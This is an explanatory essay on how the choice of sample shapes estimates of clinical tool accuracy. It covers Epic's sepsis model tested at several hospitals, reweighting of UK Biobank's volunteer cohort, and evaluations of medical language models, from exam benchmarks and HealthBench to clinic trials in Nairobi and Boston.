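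The last column matters for anyone relying on the 60% sensitivity. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients get no usable warning. Counting them as missed, as one would count an ungradable retinal photograph that nobody follows up, lowers sensitivity to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

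### Silent testing

The four hospitals were already showing the model's alerts to staff, which can distort a test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert can help create the diagnosis that makes it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts.

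A silent test avoids the problem. The hospital connects the model to its live records, and the model scores every eligible patient as it would in use, but the software stores the scores without showing them to anyone. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both ran silent tests.

Silent testing is the nearest equivalent in this field to enrolling consecutive patients in an eye-screening trial. It covers all the patients who pass through the hospital's own wards, and the model has only the data available at the time. Historical records can misrepresent when data became available, because a laboratory result may carry the time of the blood sample even though the ward saw it an hour later. A silent test costs little once the model is connected to the hospital's live data, and it puts no patient at risk from a false alarm.

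A silent test still has the problem of missed cases that affects breast screening, because a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected gets no cultures or antibiotics and so counts as free of sepsis under Sepsis-3. The test also can't show whether staff would act on the alerts or whether patients would benefit.

Even in a silent test, the results can depend on which moments are sampled. Dutta and colleagues conclude that their model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds for scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order under the Sepsis-3 definition. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose, which suggests that this restriction also changed which patients were in the sample.

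### Broad external validation or repeated local testing

Researchers disagree about what hospitals should require after the experience with Epic's first model. The traditional answer is external validation at more hospitals. Youssef and colleagues want to replace this with "recurring local validation". Each hospital would test a model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it using data from the silent run, and keep checking it while it is in use.

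Like Sperrin and colleagues, who call for targeted validation, Youssef's team objects that an external dataset may contain the wrong patients, since researchers usually pick it because it is convenient and available. They cite a 2020 paper by Futoma and colleagues, *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*, to support the point that passing an external test does not guarantee success elsewhere. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as which tests doctors order and when, and Youssef's team sees no reason why such a model should transfer. If a program for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. Two hospitals with similar patients may still have different routines, and nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are.

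The thresholds in the four-hospital study strongly support local testing. A threshold score of 14 at Michigan gave the same sensitivity as 37 at Emory, and neither hospital could have learned from an external study which threshold to use.

However, an external test exposed the weaknesses of the first Epic model, years after hospitals had begun to use it. Many hospitals adopt such tools without testing them, and a hospital choosing between products needs evidence before it pays for one. Independent researchers also have less reason to present the results favourably than the vendor or a hospital that has already bought the product. Only a study of many hospitals can show how much accuracy varies between them and where it tends to be low. A cancer centre, for example, could learn from the nine-hospital study to expect low accuracy.

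Local testing is hardest for small hospitals. Many lack the analysts to define sepsis in their records, check the data and retrain a model, and they have few patients with sepsis. Dutta's study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Together they had 102 Sepsis-3 cases in five and a half months, an average of about 50 each. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 60% runs from about 46% to 72%. The two hospitals had only 19 cases between them under the SEP-1 definition.

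Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 sepsis cases. One of the study's two academic hospitals would see that many in five or six weeks, but one of the small hospitals would need more than three years.

Even a result from a perfect local sample might not hold later, because patients, laboratory tests, record-keeping and treatment habits change. US quality rules, for example, encourage hospitals to treat sepsis early, which changes what a model can learn from treatment orders. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT in which the first Epic model's predictive value dropped significantly over time. Dutta's team saw no decline from week to week, but their study lasted less than six months.

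For these reasons, Youssef's suggestion that external validation may be unnecessary goes too far. A large hospital can reasonably rely mainly on its own silent tests, but a small one has to use evidence from other hospitals, preferably several of similar size with similar patients, and check its own cases for large errors. It can also track the share of patients the model flags each week. A sudden shift in that share would show within days that something had changed, although it would not show how accurate the model was.

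## UK Biobank: whether weighting can repair a volunteer sample

UK Biobank holds health records, measurements and blood samples from half a million people, and researchers use it to look for causes of disease and build models that predict it. Its organisers used a proper sampling frame, the lists of people registered with the National Health Service, but they could not control who ended up in the sample because each person decided whether to take part.

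### Who came and who stayed away

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank sent invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres, and 503,317 (5.45%) joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) compared these volunteers with the other people invited and with national surveys. The participation rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. It was 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those aged 40 to 44.

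The volunteers were also healthier. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of volunteers smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey. Death rates are the most reliable comparison because they come from official registers. At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rate was 46% below the national rate in men and 56% below it in women. Prostate cancer, however, was more common among the volunteers, perhaps because health-conscious men more often have the blood test that leads to its diagnosis. Volunteer bias, the error that arises when people who agree to take part differ from those who don't, can therefore raise a measured disease rate as well as lower it.

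Clinical prediction models built on the cohort can inherit this bias. In an early example from 2015, Ganna and Ingelsson used data from 498,103 participants to study what predicts death within five years.

### The case against representative samples

Many epidemiologists think UK Biobank's low response rate matters little. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, point out that immunologists who experiment on hamsters do not seek a representative sample of hamsters. To learn whether smoking damages arteries, a scientist needs a fair comparison between smokers and non-smokers, and the people compared need not resemble the nation. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* (2025) notes, in discussing this argument, that a representative sample can even hide an effect that occurs at only some ages if researchers pool everyone. Fry and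 colleagues likewise say that a study of ethnicity and disease should recruit many people from each ethnic group, because a representative British sample would be mostly white.

The best evidence for this position is *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* (Batty, Gale and colleagues, 2020), which compared the cohort with 18 English and Scottish health surveys with an average response rate of 68%. Death rates from cardiovascular disease and cancer were markedly lower in UK Biobank, but the links between risk factors and death were mostly similar. People who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who had never smoked in UK Biobank, and 1.99 times in the surveys.

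Not every link matched so well. In UK Biobank, men died of cardiovascular disease at 3.8 times the rate of women, compared with 2.2 times in the surveys. This fits Fry's finding that death rates were further below the national figure among female volunteers than among male volunteers. *Associations between multimorbidity and adverse health outcomes in UK Biobank* (2022) points out that surveys may also involve visits and procedures, so the sickest people may be missing from both the surveys and UK Biobank. That study instead compared UK Biobank with routine health records, and it also found that some links with mortality agreed. However, estimates became unreliable for people with many long-term conditions, and UK Biobank was likely to underestimate absolute event rates.

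One of the two main arguments against Rothman's position is that a cause may have a stronger effect in some people than in others. If those people are less likely to volunteer, the average effect among volunteers differs from the average effect in everyone else, even when the comparison within the study is unbiased. Keyes and Westreich raised the consequences of UK Biobank's unrepresentative sample in *The Lancet* in 2019.

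The other argument is that volunteering can distort comparisons between groups. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*. In census data for the areas and ages that UK Biobank invited, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. Among the volunteers, those born before 1950 were slightly less likely to do so, probably because older people in poor health stayed at home and those who felt well went to the assessment centre.

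Both sides have a point, because whether a study needs a representative sample depends on its purpose. Rothman and colleagues accept that opinion polls and public-health applications may need one. A tool's accuracy is much more like a poll result than a law of biology. Their argument therefore supports using volunteers to train a model or show that it is feasible, but not to claim how well it will work in deployment.

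Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, proposes asking how well a sample's findings apply to a named target population instead of whether the sample is representative. Sperrin and colleagues take the same approach to validation.

### Correct associations, wrong risks

A model can estimate every association correctly and still give patients the wrong risk. Suppose smoking doubles the five-year risk of death both in volunteers and in the population, but the risk for non-smokers is 2% among volunteers and 4% in the population. A model built on the volunteers would estimate a smoker's risk at 4%, when it is really 8%. If doctors offer a preventive treatment only to people with a predicted risk above 5%, this smoker will not get it.

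The error is smaller if the model includes factors that help explain why volunteers are healthier, such as smoking, weight and existing illness. The remaining health difference comes from things nobody recorded, such as how quickly a person sees a doctor about a new symptom. Scaling the predictions up to match national death rates would correct their average, but not necessarily the predictions for each group.

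A model can also rank people less accurately in a volunteer sample. Van Alten and colleagues found that the volunteers varied less than the people invited. The standard deviation of age, for example, was 8.3 years among volunteers and 9.0 among those invited. When ages vary less, age is less useful for distinguishing between people, so a model that relies heavily on it may have a lower AUC among volunteers than in the population.

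### How reweighting works

When researchers add cancers to a mammography test set, they know what fraction of the healthy women they kept, and the weights follow from that. No one knows the chance that a particular person would volunteer for UK Biobank, so researchers have to estimate it from the traits they can see. To estimate a tool's sensitivity in a target population, they would take these steps:

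1. Obtain a sample of the target population with the same traits recorded as in the study, such as age, sex and deprivation. It need not show who has the disease.
2. Combine this sample with the study participants, and fit a model that predicts from the traits which of the two groups a person belongs to.
3. Give each study participant a weight equal to the odds of belonging to the target sample, which is the predicted probability of being in the target sample divided by the predicted probability of being in the study.
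4. Add up the weights of the diseased participants whom the tool flagged, and divide by the total weight of all the diseased participants.

Groups with very large weights are underrepresented in the study, and Sperrin and colleagues suggest using the weights to find patients for whom a model may perform poorly.

Suppose that deprived patients make up 10% of the people with the disease in a volunteer study and 40% of those in the target population. The tool detects the disease in 60% of deprived volunteers and 80% of other volunteers. For simplicity, the table covers only people with the disease, with 1,000 in the study and 1,000 in the target population.

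| | Deprived | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| People in the target population | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Weight | 4 | 0.67 | |
| Flagged in the study | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Flagged after weighting | 240 | 480 | 720 |

The raw sensitivity is 78% and the weighted sensitivity is 72%. The weighted figure is correct if no unmeasured trait affects both who joins the study and how well the tool works, and if every kind of patient in the target population also occurs in the study.

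Suppose that deprived people who volunteer are healthier than deprived people who don't, and that their disease is easier to detect. If the tool would find the disease in only 50% of all deprived patients, it would flag 200 of the 400 in the target population, and the true sensitivity would be 68%. Weighting would still give 72%, because it counts each deprived volunteer four times and adds no data on the deprived people who didn't volunteer. Without those data, the study can't determine whether the true sensitivity is 72% or 68%.

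The condition on unmeasured traits is especially hard to meet for tools that read images. Two people of the same age and postcode can have tumours that look very different on a scan. If people with conspicuous tumours are more likely to end up in a study, weighting by age and deprivation will not reveal that.

Weighting also requires the sample to include enough people from every group in the target population. UK Biobank recruited nobody over 69, so no weights can make it represent 80-year-olds. It recruited 236 people of Bangladeshi origin, but they made up 0.05% of the volunteers, compared with 0.33% of people in the same age range in the 2011 census. Each would need to count about seven times as much as an average volunteer. If a disease affects 1% of them, the estimate of a tool's sensitivity in this group would be based on two or three patients.

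Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few people come to dominate the result. If the weights average 1, the effective sample size is

effective sample size = n / (1 + variance of the weights)

In the worked example the variance is 1, so the 1,000 diseased participants give about as much information as 500 would without weights.

### Tests of weighting in UK Biobank

Van Alten and colleagues built their weights from the 2011 census, to which 95% of people had responded. They took a random 5% sample of the census and kept the 687,491 people whose ages and areas matched those UK Biobank had invited. Their model predicted participation from traits recorded in both the census and UK Biobank, including education, employment, home ownership, number of cars and self-reported health. Including all pairs of traits gave the model 4,820 possible predictors, and a statistical procedure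 selected the useful ones.

| | Census, people eligible | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Have a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| Average age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |

The team then compared 21 associations between pairs of these traits, and all of them differed between the volunteers and the census. In the census, for example, people in poor health were 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, but among the volunteers the gap was only 30 points. Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias for yes-or-no traits and 78% for traits with more values, such as years of education.

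These percentages overstate how well the weights work, because the team tested them on the same traits it had used to build them. In a fairer test, the team removed both traits in a pair from the model before checking that pair, and the weights corrected about 69% of the bias. That figure is more relevant to a clinical tool, since a census does not record whether the tool is right about someone. Even 69% may be too high for such a tool, because census traits are closely related to each other, so that home ownership can partly stand in for education, while a census may include nothing related to how visible a tumour is.

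Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, built their weights from 14 traits, using the Health Survey for England as the reference. The weights removed a median of 97% of the bias in correlations between those traits, though only 58% for one correlation. This test, too, used the same traits as the weights. The Health Survey is voluntary, but its participants closely matched the population on the traits it shared with the census.

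The genetic analysis provides a more independent check. Genes outside the sex chromosomes do not determine whether someone is male or female, so in an unbiased sample they should explain none of the variation in sex. In UK Biobank they appeared to explain 2.1%, a result far too strong to be due to chance. This false link can appear if genes affect volunteering differently in men and women. Weighting lowered the figure to 1.2%, which suggests that it removed less than half of the error. But the weighted estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with zero, so bias may remain, but this result cannot show how much.

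Weighting can also change results in ways that are hard to predict. Schoeler's team examined 1,690 genetic variants linked to 19 traits. Weighting changed many of the associations by at least a fifth, weakening them for 25% of the variants and strengthening them for 17%, but it reversed none. By contrast, *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (2025) reports that correction made genetic effects in UK Biobank larger. The difference may come from the traits studied, the choice of weights, or both.

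The evidence on physical activity is just as puzzling. In van Alten's analysis, weighting raised the estimated death rate of inactive people from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of very active people, which suggests that the unweighted volunteer sample substantially understated the risk. Batty's team found a stronger link between inactivity and cardiovascular death in UK Biobank than in the surveys, which suggests that the volunteer sample overstated it. The two studies defined inactivity differently and counted different deaths, so their results don't strictly conflict. Still, a developer could not have predicted the direction of the bias in one study from the other.

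Weighting greatly reduced precision in both studies. Van Alten's 491,268 volunteers gave, on average, the same precision as a representative sample of about 157,000 people, or 32% of the original number. The effective sample size in Schoeler's genetic analyses fell from about 280,000 to 100,000. These are still very large samples, and a similar loss would matter much more in a test set with a few hundred cases. But Meng's identity implies that a large sample size does not remove any bias that the weights missed.

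### Combining studies for a named target population

A developer often has several studies of the same tool, none of them conducted in the target population. A conventional meta-analysis averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average applies to a mix of the studies' patients, which may not resemble the patients at any clinic.

Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, pool the patients from several studies and weight them, following the steps above, towards a random sample of a target population that the analyst names in advance. To estimate AUC, they weight each pair of a diseased and a disease-free patient by the product of the two patients' weights. Pooling makes it easier to cover the target population, because each kind of target patient needs to appear in only one of the studies. If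 one study enrolled mainly older people and another mainly younger ones, together they can cover a population that neither covers alone.

The same result can come from the opposite direction. Analysts use the studies to model each person's chance of disease, given that person's traits, and apply this model to the people in the target sample. They also run the tool on those people. The estimated sensitivity is then

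sensitivity = (sum of the chances of disease among flagged people) / (sum of the chances of disease among everyone)

Steingrimsson and colleagues combine this with weighting in a "doubly robust" estimate, which is correct in large samples if either the weights or the disease model is correct. That protects against a badly fitted model but not against an unmeasured trait, which can make both the weights and the disease model wrong. The method also assumes that the traits include everything the tool uses as input. This is practical for a risk score with a dozen inputs but much harder for a program that reads scans. Steingrimsson and colleagues illustrate the method with data from two large lung-cancer screening trials.

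They also show how to relax the assumption that people with the same traits are equally likely to have the disease in the studies and in the target population. If the overall prevalence in the target population is known, perhaps from a disease registry, analysts can multiply everyone's odds of disease by a single factor, chosen so that the predictions match that prevalence. This adjustment could help with healthy volunteers, who have less disease than other people of their age and background. It would not fix the problem in the worked example, because analysts could know how many deprived people are ill and still not know how often the tool misses them.

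Analysts can partly check the assumptions by comparing the studies. If the assumptions hold, the studies should all give about the same answer after adjustment to the same target population. If the answers differ, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which study has the problem. Similar answers are weaker evidence that the assumptions hold if all the studies relied on volunteers.

Planning before data collection can make the weights more trustworthy. Van Alten and colleagues advise new biobanks to ask some of their questions in the same words as a census, so that researchers can build weights later. Similarly, developers of a clinical test set could record age, deprivation, symptoms and route of referral in the same way as the clinics that will use the tool.

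Researchers can then use a small sample of people who would not have volunteered to test whether the tool works as well for them as for volunteers, which weighting cannot show. In the worked example, they could pick 200 deprived patients with the disease at random from routine records and run the tool on their stored data. If the tool detected the disease in half of them, the 95% interval would run from about 43% to 57%, which would rule out the 60% measured in volunteers. This test would need far fewer patients than the original study.

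## Language models: exam questions, written cases and real patients

UK Biobank's organisers invited people from a list, but the developers of a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and answers in ordinary prose, usually have no list of the people who will ask it for medical advice. They also can't know what those people will type. A man with chest pain may not mention that his arm hurts, because he thinks he strained it in the garden. His doctor would ask about the arm and write it down, and a model could give much better advice from the doctor's note than from the man's message. A test of clinical advice therefore samples both medical problems and the people who describe them.

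| Kind of test | Source of the medical problem | Who describes it to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions | An examiner | The examiner |
| Published case reports | A patient whom a doctor thought worth writing up | That doctor |
| Written conversations | The test's developers and the doctors they work with | The same people |
| Hospital records | Past patients of a hospital | Hospital staff |
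| Role-play studies | A written scenario | Members of the public |
| Clinic studies | Actual visits | The patient or the clinician |

### Exam questions and published cases

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical tests for language models, 21 of which mainly tested knowledge. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 96% on one well-known set, MedQA.

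Examiners choose topics to cover a syllabus, so a rare disease may come up as often as a common one. They also supply all the facts a candidate needs and make sure one of the listed answers is right. A real visit may not provide all the facts or a certain answer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 52 of 98 patients at a Boston clinic received a final diagnosis that no test had confirmed.

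Case reports describe real people, but doctors tend to write up unusual or instructive illnesses, and usually only after someone has found the cause. One test in Gong's review consists of 308 such cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. A cough that cleared up without a diagnosis is unlikely to be among them. Exam questions and published cases are both convenience samples, because their relation to the patients a clinic sees is unknown. A high score on them shows that a model has medical knowledge, which is a feasibility claim.

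Gong and colleagues contrast the exam scores with scores of 45% to 69% on tests that imitate clinical practice. The percentages measure different things, which weakens the comparison. One practice test's score is the share of diagnoses a model got right, and another's is the share of points its answers earned. A fairer comparison gives models the same kind of problem in two forms. In a study that Gong and colleagues cite, diagnostic accuracy was 82% when models read a case summary and 62.7% when they had to obtain the facts through dialogue.

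### Written conversations

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 written health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and a model's score is the share of the available points it earns by meeting them. Doctors have also written replies for comparison, but they don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

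*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test, which covers questions that clinicians ask at work. Its developers selected 525 examples from 15,079 candidates. They made examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models about 3.5 times as common as in the candidate pool. In about a third of the examples, a doctor was trying to make the model fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

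This is enrichment, as in the mammography test sets, and it has a similar effect on the average. Suppose 20% of the candidate examples are difficult, and a model scores 40 on those and 80 on the rest, for an average of 72. If the developers raise the share of difficult examples to 70% in the test, the same model scores 52. Reweighting could recover the 72, but that would still be an average over conversations that doctors wrote for OpenAI.

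Enriching the test with examples the model failed probably understates its lead over doctors, because a person may find those examples easy. However, OpenAI designed the test and the scoring, which could bias the comparison in the model's favor.

Before the product's launch, OpenAI also had doctors try it on 6,924 conversations in their everyday work, and the doctors rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That figure and the 59.0 can both be right because they come from different conversations and use different scales. Neither measures how often the product makes errors in the clinics that now use it.

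Newer models score higher. Vellum, a software company, lists a score of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, adjusted for answer length. That figure dates from the model's launch and is provisional, because OpenAI (2026) found that it had set up the tests incorrectly and revised the model's HealthBench results in September.

### How rarely tests have used patients

An earlier review, which Gong and colleagues cite, found that only 5% of 761 evaluations used data from real patient care. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 simulated scenarios and 1,704 exam-style tasks. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials. The two reviews may have counted differently, so the rise from 5%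 to 23% is only a rough sign of progress.

Reviews of single specialties report similar findings. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found real patient data in 24% of 187 studies, while another 26% did not describe their data well enough to tell. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 21 of 31 studies used invented or curated cases.

A study that uses real patient records can still have an unsuitable sample. In 2024 Hager and colleagues tested open models based on Llama 2 on the records of 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. The models had to request examinations and tests before they made a diagnosis. They did worse than doctors, often departed from treatment guidelines, and could change their diagnosis when the same information arrived in a different order. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis,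 so the study could not measure false alarms in people whose pain had no serious cause. Those models are long obsolete, but testing newer ones on the same patients would have the same limitation.

### When members of the public do the typing

A randomised University of Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2025) sampled users instead of patients. The researchers gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

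When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Some left important details out of what they told the models, and others did not accept a correct suggestion.

The models, which included GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the 35% is weak evidence of how people would do with current ones. The participants were also acting. Someone who is really ill can report symptoms that no script mentions, but may be too frightened or confused to describe them well. The study still shows that a model's score on a complete written case can be a poor predictor of how well its users will do.

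The same caution applies to clinicians. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the two together did not always do better than the model alone.

### Visits to clinics in Nairobi and Boston

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Its program AI Consult sends the notes from a visit to a language model, which looks for mistakes and suggests changes.

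In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, which they did in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 of those consultations. The doctors judged that 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, and that the clinician had followed at least part of it in 67 cases. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. The clinicians had in effect selected the sample by choosing when to ask for advice, so if they mostly asked about puzzling patients, the rate across all visits would probably be lower than 7.8%.

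The results also depend on who reviews the cases. An internal audit of 100 randomly chosen cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards.

The second version shows a green, yellow or red signal. It runs automatically in every visit, so clinicians no longer decide which patients it covers. Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, studied a rollout in which a randomly chosen half of the clinicians received it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a separate randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Both studies used GPT-4o. In Boston, Brodeur and colleagues tested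 AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment and suggests possible diagnoses.

| | AI Consult rollout | AI Consult trial | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 | April to November 2025 |
| Visits recorded, screened or scheduled | 87,931 | 17,626 | 1,452 |
| Visits analysed | 39,579 | 9,347 | 98 |
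| Share analysed | 45% | 53% | 7% |
| Main measure | Errors found by doctors reading the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days | Whether AMIE listed the final diagnosis |

The rollout study left out visits in which clinicians write few notes, such as requests for over-the-counter medicines, and patients who had not agreed to research use of their data. The researchers randomly picked 5,666 of the remaining visits for 108 doctors to rate. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in diagnostic errors was about one for every 18 visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had the program, but they saw only the notes, so care could look better than it was if the program prompted clinicians to write fuller notes.

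The trial's researchers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit or a harm.

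The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions partly because the trial randomised 103 clinicians instead of individual patients. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, for whom a mistake could have mattered most. Only 1.5% of its patients were over 55, so it provides little evidence about older people with several long-term illnesses.

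AMIE's study had a much narrower sample. Patients needed English as their recorded primary language, an account on the clinic's website, and a computer or other non-phone device. The researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental-health complaints. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits, but 51% of the participants were under 50. During the chat, two people wanted to discuss an excluded problem instead of the reason on their record, which the researchers could have discovered only by talking to patients.

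AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 55. These figures may be slightly too high because AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the final diagnoses it was scored against. The patient's own clinician could read AMIE's list before the appointment, and in cases without a confirming test, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgment.

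A doctor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. With 100 completed chats, this result is compatible with a true rate of safety stops of up to 3.6%. The study had no comparison group, but randomised trials of chatbots for patients now exist. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one in primary care, and *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports another in patients moving from primary to specialist care.

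### Weak models and wrong samples

A model may do worse in a clinic than on a test because it is weak at something the clinic requires, or because the test contains too few of the clinic's hard cases. The two causes interact. The table shows error rates for two hypothetical models. In the test, 95% of messages contain all the important facts, compared with 40% in the clinic.

| Model | Errors, complete messages | Errors, incomplete messages | Errors in the test | Errors in the clinic |
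|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 50% | 21.5% | 38% |
| Newer | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 12.8% |

The newer model is much safer both on the test and in the clinic. But its error rate in the clinic is 4.4 times its error rate on the test, compared with 1.8 times for the older model. As models improve, the choice of sample can therefore matter more to anyone who relies on a test score.

Researchers can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning, a 2025 model, scored 67.2% on the same conversations. It also reports that the error rate on a set of high-stakes conversations fell from 20.6% to 0.4%. Because the sample was the same, the older model's failures there were due to the model. In the Oxford study, the models stayed the same and the people typing changed, so the drop from 95% to under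 35% came from the interaction with users.

Models have continued to improve. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of doctors rated answers by GPT-5.5 Instant above answers written by other doctors. The model also missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for information it needed. Better questions should help with the problem the Oxford study found, but only a new study with real users can show how much.

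The Kenyan trial also does not show what a current model would achieve, because GPT-4o was already far behind newer models when the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the anonymised notes and ratings from 2,000 of the visits. Other researchers could then run newer models on the same notes and see how much the advice improves, but they could not tell whether clinicians would follow it.

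### What constructed tests do well

Written cases are the only practical way to test some situations. If one health conversation in 1,000 concerns an emergency, researchers would have to read 100,000 real conversations to find 100 emergencies. A group of doctors could write 100 in a few days. Written cases also contain no private information. In the AMIE study, hospital staff had to remove identifying details from every transcript by hand before Google could analyse it.

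Being able to repeat a test matters more for language models than for most clinical software because developers replace the models so often. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, about two months after GPT-5.3 Instant. Researchers cannot repeat a trial with 14 days of follow-up and an expert panel quickly enough to test each release, but a developer can run a new model on HealthBench immediately and compare the result with those of earlier models.

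Constructed tests also protect patients, because a model that misses a heart attack in a written case should not go on to a clinic. Google's researchers tested AMIE on actors before letting it talk to patients, and they excluded mental-health complaints from the Boston study because the earlier simulations had not covered them.

An average over written cases does not estimate any clinic's error rate. The people who write the cases decide how many emergencies, rashes and drug questions to include, and adding 500 emergencies would change the average even if a clinic's patients stayed the same. Gong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 58.6% to 61.3% around one model's HealthBench score. Like any such interval for a convenience sample, it does not account for the difference between those conversations and what patients type.

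### A target population for a general-purpose tool

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI. They include patients with new symptoms, parents of sick children, people who want a laboratory result explained, and people comparing insurance plans. No single intended use covers them all, so there is no single target population to sample.

Researchers could define the population as all health conversations in a given month and sample from the company's logs. OpenAI does something similar by running automatic monitors on real conversations, and reports that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. These conversations come from the target users asking their own questions, which no written test can offer. But software decides what counts as an error, and nobody finds out what happened to the patients.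 The 71% is also a relative fall, so the rate itself could have gone from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

A sample of conversations also gives more weight to people who use the tool often. If one person has 50 conversations in a month and 50 others have one each, on average half of the sample comes from the first person. The population can also change. People who learn to trust a model may bring it more serious problems, so its error rate could rise even if its answers to any given question have improved.

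The outcome is as hard to define as the population. Agweyu and colleagues point out that a measure specific to one disease misses most of what a general tool does in primary care, while deaths and hospital admissions are too rare to serve as the outcome in a trial of realistic size.

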